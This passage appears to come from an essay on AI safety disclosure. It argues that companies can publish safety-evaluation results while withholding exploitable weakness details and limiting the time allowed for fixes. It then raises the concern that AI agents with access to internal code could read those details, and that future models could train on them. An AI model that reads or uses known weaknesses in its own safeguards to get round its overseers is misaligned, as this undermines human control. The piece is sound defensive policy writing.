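Companies can keep the direction private and publish the rest. For a weakness that an adversary could exploit, a company might publish only whether the high-confidence margin exceeds the largest plausible attack, and give reviewers the full version. Anthropic's policy already allows it to withhold information that someone could use to cause harm, as long as it discloses the omission and tries to explain it. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That time should be limited, or a company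 could suppress a bad result indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

Keeping the full form from the public doesn't protect it from an adversary inside the company. AI agents that work on the company's code may be able to read it along with other internal documents, and later models may train on whatever the company publishes. The company should therefore store the details of its weakest direction where its agents can't read them, and test that restriction when it red-teams.
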